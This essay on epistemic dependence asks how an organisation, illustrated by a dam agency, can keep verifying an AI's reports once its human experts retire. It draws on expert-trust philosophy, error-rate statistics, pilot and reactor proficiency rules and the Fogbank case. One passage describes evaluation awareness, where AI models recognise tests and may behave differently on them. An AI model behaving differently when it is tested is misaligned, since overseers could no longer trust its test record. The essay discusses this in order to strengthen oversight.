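Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asks how a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies, and many could not assess them. Hardwig answers that a lay person has good reason to believe a claim if he has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for it. The lay person needs to know that the expert has done the necessary research, but he doesn't need to be able to follow it. Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because a person who insisted on making up his own mind about everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

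Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics experiment that no single person could have done. The 1983 paper reporting it had 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

However, Hardwig argues that a chain of people relying on each other is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. A lay person who asks one expert about another only adds a link to the chain. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes his claim that the lay person has no evidence. Hardwig had anticipated this objection and replied that even if we call the lay person's reasons evidence, they still depend on the expert's reasons.

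At the dam agency, the director relies on a reviewer, who relies on the AI's report. The chain used to end with a senior engineer who had studied the piezometer readings herself.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Hardwig thought lay people could unmask only the more obvious frauds without an expert's help. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was somewhat more hopeful. He considered a novice choosing between two experts who contradict each other, and listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The agency could use this list if two AI systems disagreed about the dam, or if its AI disagreed with a retired engineer.

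Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, which only specialists can judge, and exoteric ones, which a novice can check. Most steps in a technical argument are esoteric, so the novice has to judge how well each expert argues. If one expert rebuts all of her opponent's points and her opponent rebuts none of hers, she probably knows more. Goldman puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too. Such replies are even weaker evidence about AI systems, since nearly all of them are fluent. According to research reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, an AI's explanation also may not describe how it reached its answer. In one study they cite, AI explanations helped people check facts faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing. The agency can still use the exoteric statements, such as a claim about last October's readings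 that anyone can look up.

The agreement of other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The agreement of a thousand followers is no further evidence that he is right, even though each of them is right exactly as often as he is. In general, a second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

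Suppose the chance that the piezometer is faulty is initially 50 percent. An AI blames the instrument in 90 percent of cases where it is faulty and 30 percent of cases where it is not, so its verdict that the instrument is faulty raises the chance to 75 percent. A second AI agrees with the first 95 percent of the time, whether the first is right or wrong, so its agreement leaves the chance at 75 percent. An engineer agrees with the first AI in 90 percent of cases where it is right and 30 percent of cases where it is wrong, so her agreement would raise the chance to 90 percent, although she agrees less often than the second AI. Since language models share many mistakes, other AI systems may be more like the second AI than the engineer.

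Credentials are also a kind of agreement, because Goldman assumes that experts award them to candidates who have mastered what those experts consider the field's basic methods and facts. A certificate for an AI is therefore only as reliable as the experts who tested it. After they retire, it is still some evidence about the version they tested. A new certificate would have to come from people who cannot judge the work or from another AI, which would again raise the problem of independence. Human credentials can also outlast the skill behind them. Goldman thought that if novices could verify a few experts, they could reasonably trust the people those experts trained. But the agency's younger engineers may hold the same licence as the seniors without the same training.

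A layperson can judge interests and biases without knowing any engineering. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The director can ask who sells the AI, whether the same company sells the checker, and what the developer rewarded during training. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. But their developers do face such pressure, and an AI with no conflict of interest can still be wrong. Goldman also warns that outsiders struggle to detect a bias that a whole field shares, and a bias common to all the leading AI systems would be just as hard to detect.

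Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging an expert. Even a novice who couldn't tell whether the expert's answers were right when she gave them can sometimes check them later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to see. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can infer that she knows something he doesn't. This reasoning applies equally to an AI, even if no human astronomers remain, but it covers only questions whose answers eventually become visible to everyone.

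### Whether an AI can be the end of the chain

Some philosophers would accept an AI at the end of Hardwig's chain. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Hauswald argues that AI can be an authority in a functional sense, because its users face the same knowledge gap and opacity as people who consult a human authority.

Lange gives the usual argument for deferring completely to such an authority. Suppose the AI is right about 95 percent of odd readings and an engineer is right about 70 percent, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about whether an instrument is faulty, the AI is right 89 percent of the time. If the engineer overruled the AI whenever they disagreed, the agency's accuracy would fall from 95 to 70 percent. On this view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, the engineer should replace her own reasons with the AI's verdict, as a nurse reads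 a thermometer instead of feeling the patient's forehead.

Other philosophers say somebody has to understand the reasons. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, distinguishes reliance, which can only be disappointed, from trust, which can be betrayed. Scientists trust colleagues whose work they cannot check, because those colleagues can take responsibility for it. On the prevailing view, as Koskinen reconstructs it, scientists may also use an instrument they don't understand, but only if someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. For many AI systems nobody can fully do this, because the computation is too fast and complex for a person to follow. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be experts and can have only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

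Those who would trust a reliable AI can reply that people have long relied on things they could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did. Human experts are partly opaque too, and Koskinen accepts that researchers are not fully aware of their own thinking. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) sets the less demanding condition that people sufficiently understand what a technology does and cannot do. Careful testing could provide much of that understanding even if nobody can follow the computation.

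Those who demand understanding can reply that a record shows how often an AI is right, but not whether it is right this time. Suppose the AI is right on 95 percent of odd readings overall, but on only 40 percent of those from embankments with a buried layer of sand. An engineer who is right on 70 percent of those should overrule it there, but she can do so only if she recognises the layer and knows that it matters. The comparison with a thermometer also has limits. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes AI systems as instruments that learn, and notes that they make inferences that scientists used to make themselves. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, also treat AI as a new case, something that may be both an instrument and an expert.

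Lange proposes a compromise in which people defer to a proven AI by default but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There are signs of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the AI probably did not consider.

Lange expects this rule to slow the loss of expertise, because people have to stay alert for these situations. That seems too optimistic for the dam agency. A clerk can notice that two AI systems disagree, but it takes an engineer to see that a dam is unlike the ones the AI was right about, or that something is missing from the report. An engineer who normally defers to the AI will get little practice at either. Lange also accepts that few current AI systems would qualify as authorities, since they would need sustained accuracy and continuing checks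 of their reliability.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, also think that people can use a system responsibly without understanding how it works, provided they have well-developed judgement and know enough about what it does. In one of their examples, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human looks at the video and sees that there is no weapon. The dam's reviewer has no such video, so she needs technical knowledge as well as good judgement to see the mistake.

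For the dam agency, the argument for requiring people to understand the AI's reasons seems stronger, because the AI could have a good record overall and still be wrong about this dam. But the agency may soon have nobody who understands those reasons, and it will then have to decide how much to rely on the record alone.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the senior engineers verified 300 of the AI's answers before they left and found no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, because an AI that is wrong once in a thousand cases will usually get 300 in a row right. If the error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is approximately

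p = 3/n

With 300 clean cases, the agency can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most 1 percent. If the rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time. With 20 clean cases, the limit is about 14 percent. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent, and two would raise it to about 2.1 percent.

Showing that an error is rare takes a very long record. To show that the AI wrongly clears a dam at most once in 10,000 reports, the agency would need about 30,000 verified reports without such a mistake, which is more than any dam agency has.

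The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 answers came from ten reports on each of 30 dams, and the AI tends to get everything right or everything wrong about a given dam, the record provides little more evidence than 30 independent cases would, and the limit is then about 10 percent.

### Why the unchecked cases may be worse

The calculation assumes that the cases people checked are like a random sample of those the AI will face. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about recent methods that use verified examples to decide when to accept an AI's output. These methods' guarantees hold only as far as the examples represent the system's actual work. This assumption could easily fail at the dam agency.

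Checkable cases tend to be easier. The agency is more likely to have verified a routine calculation than an explanation of an odd reading, because confirming the explanation may require a borehole. If only 15 of the 300 cases involved odd readings, the limit on the error rate for such readings would be about 18 percent instead of 1 percent. An AI that got one in ten odd readings wrong would still have about a one in five chance of getting all 15 right.

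The agency can partly avoid this problem by choosing at random which reports to verify, before anyone knows how difficult they will be. But some of the reports it picks may be impossible to verify. Suppose a fifth of all reports cannot be verified, and the 300 clean cases came from the other four fifths. If the agency assumes nothing about the reports it cannot verify, it has to allow for all of them being wrong, and the overall error rate could then be as high as about 21 percent. To claim a lower figure, it would need an engineer to give it a reason to think that the AI does nearly as well on those reports as on the rest.

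The AI or the world may also have changed since people checked the answers. Wood and Rebera point out that developers who retrain a system every few weeks or months may replace each version before anyone can review it fully. If the agency verifies 30 cases a year and its supplier replaces the model every year, it can never show that the current version's error rate is below about 10 percent. The new model may well be better, but the agency can't establish that from the old record. The agency could keep using the old version to preserve its record, but it would miss any improvements. Even then, its dams would age and heavier storms might become more common, so the old cases would gradually become less relevant.

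Finally, an AI may behave differently when it recognises a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Recent measurements indicate that leading AI models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use better than chance, and some remark in their written reasoning that they are probably being tested. A model could behave differently on tests without intending to deceive, for example because it has learned to take more care over questions that look like an exam. A clean record on test cases would then show only that its error rate on tests is low, and more of the same tests would not reveal its error rate in ordinary use. The agency does better to verify answers the AI has already given in its normal work.

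### How a record ages

When nobody can verify new cases, an agency has only the old ones to rely on. Suppose the dam agency's engineers verified 60 answers a year for five years, found no errors and then retired. Suppose also that the AI and the dams change enough that a case stops being relevant after five years. A sharp cut-off is a simplification, but under it the agency would have 300 relevant cases when the engineers retired and none five years later.

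| Years since the engineers retired | Verified cases still relevant | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 240 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 180 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0 | None |

An agency that still had engineers could replace the old cases with new ones and keep the limit at 1 percent. The AI could be equally good at both agencies, but only the agency with engineers would have current evidence of that.

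The agency may not notice that it is running out of evidence, because its staff keep approving reports and the number of apparently correct answers keeps growing. These approvals are worth much less than the engineers' verified cases. If reviewers find only a fraction s of the errors, n approvals are worth about s × n verified cases. In Gan and Gan's illustration, untrained people found 12.6 percent of errors, so 100 approvals from people like them would be worth about 13 verified cases. This estimate assumes that reviewers have some chance of catching every kind of error. If they never recognise a leak that looks like a faulty instrument, no number of approvals provides evidence about whether the AI makes that error.

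The people who remain may also forget what the old cases were like. Someone has to compare this year's dam with the earlier ones to know whether the record applies to it, and a spreadsheet that lists only "300 correct" doesn't have the details needed for that comparison. The senior engineers could record the soil, foundation, instrument type and verification method for each case before they leave, but someone will still have to know which of these details matter.

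### Records that do not depend on experts

The agency can still add to a record after its engineers have gone if non-experts can see the outcome. Goldman's examples include a broken car or air conditioner that works again after someone follows the expert's advice. A bank can see whether a borrower repaid a loan, and a water company can compare a reservoir's forecast level with its actual level. A hospital can record whether a patient was alive five years after treatment without asking a specialist.

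Some records look equally simple but depend on experts. A record of correct cancer diagnoses relies on pathologists who can recognise cancer under a microscope, and a count of deaths from a particular disease relies on doctors who can identify the cause. If those people lose their skill, the records may continue but become less accurate. The same applies to a log of "faulty" piezometers if staff simply enter the AI's explanation.

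Correct predictions are also evidence of skill only if the outcomes were hard to guess. Suppose one dam in a thousand fails each year. A program that always answered "safe" would have about a 74 percent chance of being right about all 300 dams over the next year. The agency has to look separately at how the AI did on dams that turned out to be dangerous, and there may be only a few of those in the whole country. Pooling records with other agencies would help if they use the same version of the AI.

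Goldman notes that many questions put to experts have a large number of possible answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely. The dam agency could therefore ask the AI each month to predict the number that every piezometer will show the following month at different reservoir levels. A clerk could store the predictions and later compare them with the measurements. The clerk should also compare them with a simple rule, such as assuming each instrument will read the same as it did a year earlier, because an AI that does no better has shown no special knowledge. If the AI thinks a piezometer is faulty, it could also say beforehand which readings would show that the AI was mistaken.

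Such a record would be most informative about ordinary conditions. An AI could predict monthly readings accurately for twenty years and still misjudge what an extreme flood would do, because the embankment may behave differently under that load. An engineer has to decide which monthly predictions are relevant to that flood, so the agency should have its two senior engineers choose them before they retire.

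## Keeping human experts in practice, and rebuilding lost expertise

The dam agency's two senior engineers can build test cases and validate a checker before they retire, but somebody will have to do this again when the cases go out of date and the supplier replaces the AI. The agency therefore has to decide how much expertise to keep after the engineers leave, and how to maintain it.

### How large a reserve has to be

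A reserve is the verification capacity an organisation keeps ready for when its usual checker fails. Training people after the failure takes time, and existing staff may lose skill while they wait for help. A reserve that is just large enough on the first day can therefore soon become too small.

Gan and Gan calculate how much extra is needed. Suppose new training first makes a difference four periods after the checker fails. The agency must make today's decision and the next three with the people it has. If they lose 10 percent of their capability each period, a starting stock of 1 falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left for the fourth decision, the agency must start with

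1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

In general, the starting stock is K / q^(L − 1), where K is the capability the agency requires, q is the share that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training counts.

Capability here means the reviewers' squared d' minus the squared d' of untrained people, so the agency can convert it into a share of errors found. The table does this for an agency that must always find at least half of the errors while wrongly flagging 5 percent of sound cases. It takes the figure for untrained people and the 10 percent loss from Gan and Gan.

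| Periods before new training counts | Starting stock for each unit required | Errors the reviewers must find at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.37 | 60% |
| 7 | 1.88 | 71% |
| 10 | 2.58 | 82% |

If each period is one year and a dam engineer takes ten years to train, the agency needs people who can find 82 percent of errors today. The 10 percent loss is hypothetical, and the agency would have to estimate its own loss by testing the same reviewers repeatedly.

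The agency needs a smaller reserve if some people are already in training. If a group that qualifies next period will add 0.3, a starting stock of 1.04 is enough instead of 1.372. The agency also needs less if its reviewers stay in practice by doing analyses by hand during the failure, or if the supplier repairs the checker before the training is complete.

The formula suits a large staff, where a few people leave each year and Gan and Gan can count their departures as part of the steady loss. It doesn't suit the dam agency well, because two people hold nearly all the capability and it will disappear at once when they retire together. Training them further beforehand would not help. The agency needs to have successors ready before the retirement date or persuade one of the two to stay longer.

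### Why the cheapest policy may keep too little

Most organisations would choose a reserve by weighing its cost against the harm it is likely to prevent, so they would give less weight to a checker failure the rarer it is. But if a minimum standard requires the agency to find half of all errors whenever the checker is down, the agency needs the same skill whether the checker fails every month or once in twenty years.

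Gan and Gan compare the two approaches for the weak, medium and strong checkers in their simulation. Without a standard, the organisation's costs per period, including the harm from missed errors, are 1.835, 1.203 and 0.701 in the model's units. Requiring the organisation to find half of the errors during a failure adds no cost with the weak and medium checkers, because the lowest-cost policy already keeps enough skill. With the strong checker, it adds 0.106, or about 15 percent. The total of 0.807 is still well below the 1.203 for the medium checker, so in this example the organisation has lower costs with the strong checker even after paying for the reserve.

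An organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm has more reason to resist such a standard. With the strong checker, it would otherwise have kept even less skill, so meeting the standard would raise its own costs by 0.190. A dam agency in this position would probably need a regulator to set the standard.

With a minimum standard, the agency also doesn't have to estimate how often its checker will fail, which it can hardly do if the checker has never failed. The standard still protects the town if errors become more common during a failure. But somebody has to choose the level, and a strict standard can be very expensive. To find 99 percent of errors without the medium checker, the reviewers would need 6.3 times the capability that the cheapest policy gives them.

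Reviewers can also make up for missing skill by objecting more readily. In the simulation, reviewers who had relied on the strong checker find 21.5 percent of errors when it first fails if they are allowed to wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases, and 50.6 percent if they are allowed to wrongly flag 20 percent. Finding 90 percent of errors would require a capability of 8.31 at the lower false-alarm rate and 4.26 at the higher one.

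With the extra caution, the agency would question 20 out of 100 sound dams instead of five. Each alarm could lead to a borehole, a survey or a lowered reservoir, and someone would have to work out which alarms were justified. An agency could manage this for a few months, but doing it permanently would use up the expert time it is short of.

### Reactor operators and airline pilots

Some regulators already require licensed experts to stay in practice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses*, the US rules for people who run nuclear reactors, requires power-reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a qualified operator, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming.

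Routine shifts would not prepare operators for an accident, so the rules also require an operating skills test every year and a continuing training programme with written examinations. Operators must practise some emergencies every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system. They can practise on a simulator that closely resembles their plant. Those who do poorly go into an accelerated programme.

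Airline pilots have a simpler rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, and a suitable simulator counts. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more of each under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing from an instrument approach in the lowest visibility the airline is authorised for. The check pilot must then certify that the pilot is proficient, and may require further manoeuvres before doing so.

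The airline rule doesn't set how much of a flight the pilot has to fly by hand. In 2013, after an analysis of flight data found that errors in flying by hand had increased, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, issued a safety alert. *Manual Flight Operations* warned that continuous use of automatic systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights with a light workload.

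Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA could not tell whether this had happened. Of the nine randomly selected airlines that auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but nobody had checked this across the industry.

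The tests had a similar weakness. One pilot who evaluated other pilots for the FAA told the auditors that most switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the risk of a mistake. A test like that measures how well the pilot and the autopilot do together. The auditors also describe a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots. Although 80 percent said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, the group's average scores on basic manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the FAA's standard of 4.

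More recent evidence suggests that pilots still get little manual practice. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a safety group for the Americas, reports that manual flying averaged less than five minutes of total flight time in data from three large airlines. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, reports that some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA recommends manual practice but does not require it. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) suggests more extensive manual flying in normal operations, but EASA is wary of this and wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first.

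EASA has reason to be cautious, because a pilot who practises on a scheduled flight does so with passengers on board. The dam agency has an easier choice, because an engineer can analyse a dam unaided, compare her result with the AI's and investigate any difference before anyone acts on either.

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations that check AI output could copy the reactor rules. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, sit a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The organisation would base the minimum on the share of errors it needs people to find, not on a number of hours. Existing AI law doesn't go this far. They point out that the European Union's AI Act requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems but leaves open how those people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

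### What employers and tools can do

Reviewers may lose a skill through lack of practice, but they may also still have it and not use it. Mitchell and colleagues collect measures against both problems from research on automation and add a few of their own. They argue for these measures but do not test them, so evidence on whether they work has to come from other studies.

The best-tested idea is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People also liked the most effective designs least, so a company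 that chooses software by user satisfaction could easily remove them.

That experiment measured attention over a short session, not whether people stayed skilled over the years. Recording a view first might also help engineers keep their skills, but only if forming the view takes real work. An engineer who glances at a graph and types "probably fine" has followed the rule without practising any analysis. Requiring a full analysis of every dam would cancel most of the savings from using the AI. The agency could instead pick one report in ten at random and have an engineer analyse that dam from the original data before seeing the AI's report.

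Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular unaided exercises and rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work. The studies of airline pilots support this to some extent, because pilots with more recent practice flew better by hand. No experiment has shown how much unaided work an expert needs, and the amount may be small in some fields. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. But those pupils were still being taught mathematics, while the dam agency's younger staff only approve reports. The agency should test its reviewers before and after it changes their workload, rather than assume that their skills will collapse or that they will adapt.

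Simulation lets people practise handling problems that rarely occur. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review of medical training, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical education. But predictable exercises can make people seem better prepared than they are. A 2013 NASA study, described by the DOT Office of Inspector General, compared how pilots handled abnormal events when these were scripted, as is common in airline training, and when they were less predictable. It found that responses learned in training might not carry over well to real flights.

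For the dam agency, a simulation could be the complete file of an old dam with the outcome removed. An engineer would receive the drawings and readings in their original order and decide at each stage what to investigate. Some files should contain faulty instruments, and some should contain nothing wrong. If the piezometer is always right and the AI always wrong, engineers will learn to distrust the AI's explanation without learning anything about water pressure.

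Other measures protect reviewers' attention. Employers can limit the length of review sessions, share long tasks between several people, and use software for checks that need no judgement. An AI agent can submit finished work for review instead of requesting approval at every step. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to drop targets for the number of approvals and to keep reviewers separate from people who benefit when a report passes. These changes seem sensible, but they do not teach anyone the skills a reviewer needs, such as how to analyse a dam.

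Employers could also watch for signs that reviewing has become a formality, such as reviewers spending less time on each report while approving just as many, or no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on whatever is measured. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the file open without reading it. Planting errors in routine work creates a test that is harder to pass without effort, provided the employer also counts false alarms. A reviewer who misses several could take an announced test, then get further training if she misses such errors again or a break if she catches them.

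### Fogbank: relearning a lost process

An institution that has lost its expertise may be able to rebuild it. The United States had to do this with Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads. Around 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, began a programme to extend the life of the W76 warhead and needed to make Fogbank again.

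The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of how the material was made in the 1980s, and that almost everyone who knew how to produce it had retired or left. Officials recognised the risk early and planned to build a new plant in time to solve any problems, and to gain experience in a small pilot plant. The auditors found that the NNSA did not carry out this plan effectively. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and the NNSA spent almost $70 million on the production problems.

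These figures don't show everything that relearning required. The delay counts only the time beyond a schedule that already allowed years for the work, and the auditors attributed it to poor management as well as lost knowledge. Even so, the NNSA had a large budget, a pilot plant and a product it had made before, which is more than many institutions would have.

Los Alamos National Laboratory explained one of the technical problems in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* later in 2009. The staff were trying to reproduce the old process, but the new material had quality problems. They eventually found that a modern cleaning step was removing an impurity that had been present in one of the original ingredients and was essential to the finished material. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down.

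Better records or a call to the retired staff would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Continuous production might have done more, because a bad batch would have appeared soon after the cleaning step changed, while people still remembered the change. The dam agency could lose knowledge in the same way if its old analyses worked partly because of something nobody thought to mention, such as an inspector's habit of tapping an instrument before reading it.

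Once the new staff understood the impurity, they could control it deliberately, which their predecessors could not. They learned about the impurity because they could test the finished material and see that it was wrong. People relearning the work at the dam agency would get no such signal from a report that wrongly cleared a dam.

### Knowledge that passes between people

Fourteen years before the Fogbank audit, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that a country could lose much of its ability to design nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into documents, equations and diagrams, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work alongside others who already can.

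Part of their evidence is that the Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to build a bomb than the Americans' three years or so. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the American project. If explicit knowledge were enough, countries that began with someone else's design should have been much faster than the first. Shortages of uranium and plutonium explain some of the delay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge.

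MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said their work depended heavily on judgement. Computer models could not capture everything that happened in an explosion, so designers had to know how far to trust them. They had learned this by predicting the results of nuclear tests and then checking their predictions against the outcomes. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the knowledge. A ban on testing could cause some of this loss even if the laboratories stayed open.

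The qualification matters because people who reinvent something already know that it is possible, and they may have better computers and instruments than the original inventors. Fogbank only partly fits the argument, because nobody had known the missing fact, even tacitly. But both cases suggest that an archive preserves less expertise than it appears to.

The argument about testing is the most relevant to the dam agency, whose staff also need to know how far to trust a model they work with. Its two senior engineers would probably pass on more in their last year by working through old cases with the younger engineers than by writing a manual. The younger engineers would commit to an answer before hearing the seniors' reasoning or learning what had happened. Recordings of these discussions would be worth keeping, since experts correcting someone often explain things they would not think to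 put in a manual.

### Relearning a field from the AI

Suppose the agency does none of this, and in fifteen years decides that it wants engineers who can check the AI. By then the AI may be able to answer more questions about embankments than any teacher the agency could hire. It will have been trained on the textbooks, students can ask it as many questions as they like, and experiments with AI tutors that give hints suggest that people can learn from one without becoming dependent on it. But the students may also learn the AI's mistakes.

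If the AI has taught reviewers to blame odd readings on faulty instruments, their approval of a report that does the same doesn't make the report more trustworthy. Switching off the AI during the review doesn't make them independent if everything they know came from it. Gan and Gan describe a simpler version of this problem, in which a reviewer and a second AI model both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

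An ordinary examination might not reveal the problem. Suppose the agency finds 100 old cases with known outcomes, and the AI is right about 90 of them. A student who has absorbed all the AI's rules also gets 90 right, but she makes the same ten mistakes, so she would catch none of its errors. Another student, who learned from old textbooks and a retired engineer, gets only 80 right. If those include seven of the ten cases the AI got wrong, he is a much more useful checker, even though he would question 17 of the AI's correct answers. The agency should therefore grade its students mainly on cases where the AI was wrong.

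This also shows that students can safely learn a good deal from the AI if the evidence used to test them comes from elsewhere. In mathematics, a student can learn a proof from an AI and then check each step herself or with a proof assistant. An engineering student can ask the AI to explain an equation and then derive it herself, but she needs evidence from the physical world to learn how a particular clay behaves after seventy years under water, because she can't derive that.

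For dams, such evidence could come from several places:

- Files in which somebody dug into the embankment and found the cause of an odd reading. Files closed on the AI's word alone would not count.
- New measurements. The student predicts what a second piezometer will show, and the agency installs one.
- Experiments. Engineers can build a small embankment, let water erode a path through it and compare the instruments' readings with what the AI taught.
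- Experts from countries or companies that kept doing the work by hand, as long as they did not learn it from the same AI.

The agency can prepare for this with little effort while its senior engineers are still there. It can mark which records predate the AI and which diagnoses somebody confirmed physically. It can also withhold some of the confirmed cases from both the AI's developer and the future students. If the AI were trained on the outcomes of those cases, it would look more reliable than it is, and the agency would have fewer of the AI's real errors to test students on.

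It would also help to teach students from more than one source. The agency could teach one group mainly with the AI and another mainly from older books, retired engineers and field work, then give both the same unsolved cases. If the groups disagreed, the agency would have a reason to investigate. Their agreement would be somewhat better evidence than agreement between two groups taught by the AI, though the AI learned from many of the same books.

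What the AI can teach also depends on what people recorded. An AI trained on the original Fogbank documents would not have learned from them that the impurity mattered, because nobody had written that down. It might still have suggested looking for an impurity. An AI that studies thousands of piezometer records may also notice patterns that no engineer described. The students could test such a suggestion with a new instrument or an experiment before relying on it.

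How far people can rebuild a field in this way depends on how much independent evidence they can still collect. Within a few years, students could relearn how to recognise a faulty piezometer, because they could quickly check their judgments against a second instrument. Relearning how an old embankment behaves in an extreme flood would be much harder, because such floods are rare, scale models reproduce them imperfectly, and the engineers who had seen one would be gone.

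## Deciding whether to act on the answer

The dam agency can't wait ten years for new engineers before it decides about the reservoir. It has the AI's report, a record of earlier answers, and whatever checks its current staff can still make. It can combine these by asking six questions in order.

1. What kind of question is this? A machine may be able to verify the answer, or events may soon test it. Otherwise somebody has to judge it.
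2. Which checks can the available people still carry out, and what share of errors do they find without the AI?
3. What limit does the AI's record put on its error rate for questions like this one?
4. What would an undetected error cost, and who would pay?
5. Could the agency undo its action if the answer turned out to be wrong?
6. Can the decision wait, and would the agency learn anything in the meantime?

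If a program can verify everything the decision depends on, the agency only needs to run the program. Otherwise, questions 2 and 3 help it estimate how likely a wrong answer is to go undetected, and questions 4 to 6 show how small that chance has to be. The agency should look at the evidence before the consequences, because managers who start by picturing a water shortage may judge the AI's record too generously.

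A machine can verify only the calculations in the dam report, so the agency has to consider more than that before acting. It can plant errors in reports to test which ones its reviewers still catch. If the AI has given 300 verified answers without a mistake, its error rate is probably no more than about 1 percent. A breach would do far more damage than lowering the reservoir, and the town would bear most of it. The agency can refill a reservoir it lowered needlessly, though this may take more than one rainy season. Nobody can undo a breach. Unless the flood season is close, the agency can probably wait a few months for a second piezometer.

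The agency has to answer the third question from verified cases, not from how smoothly the AI has seemed to work. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence supports. People rely on the system more after each satisfactory use, and severe failures may be too rare to correct them. Kasneci and Kasneci offer this as a perspective and do not measure it, but such a debt would probably grow over ten quiet years at a dam agency.

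### Options between acting and refusing

An agency that doubts the report has options besides leaving the reservoir full or draining it. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay the decision, suspend the service, use a second checking channel or bring in independent experts in time.

| Option | At the dam | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
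| Reduce what is at stake | Lower the water part of the way, or only for the flood season | Somebody who knows how much lower is safe enough |
| Set a condition for stopping | Keep the reservoir full, but lower it if any instrument passes a level agreed beforehand | Warning signs that appear early enough |
| Wait for a test | Install a second piezometer and decide once it has given readings | A dam that survives the wait, and a test that would expose the mistake |
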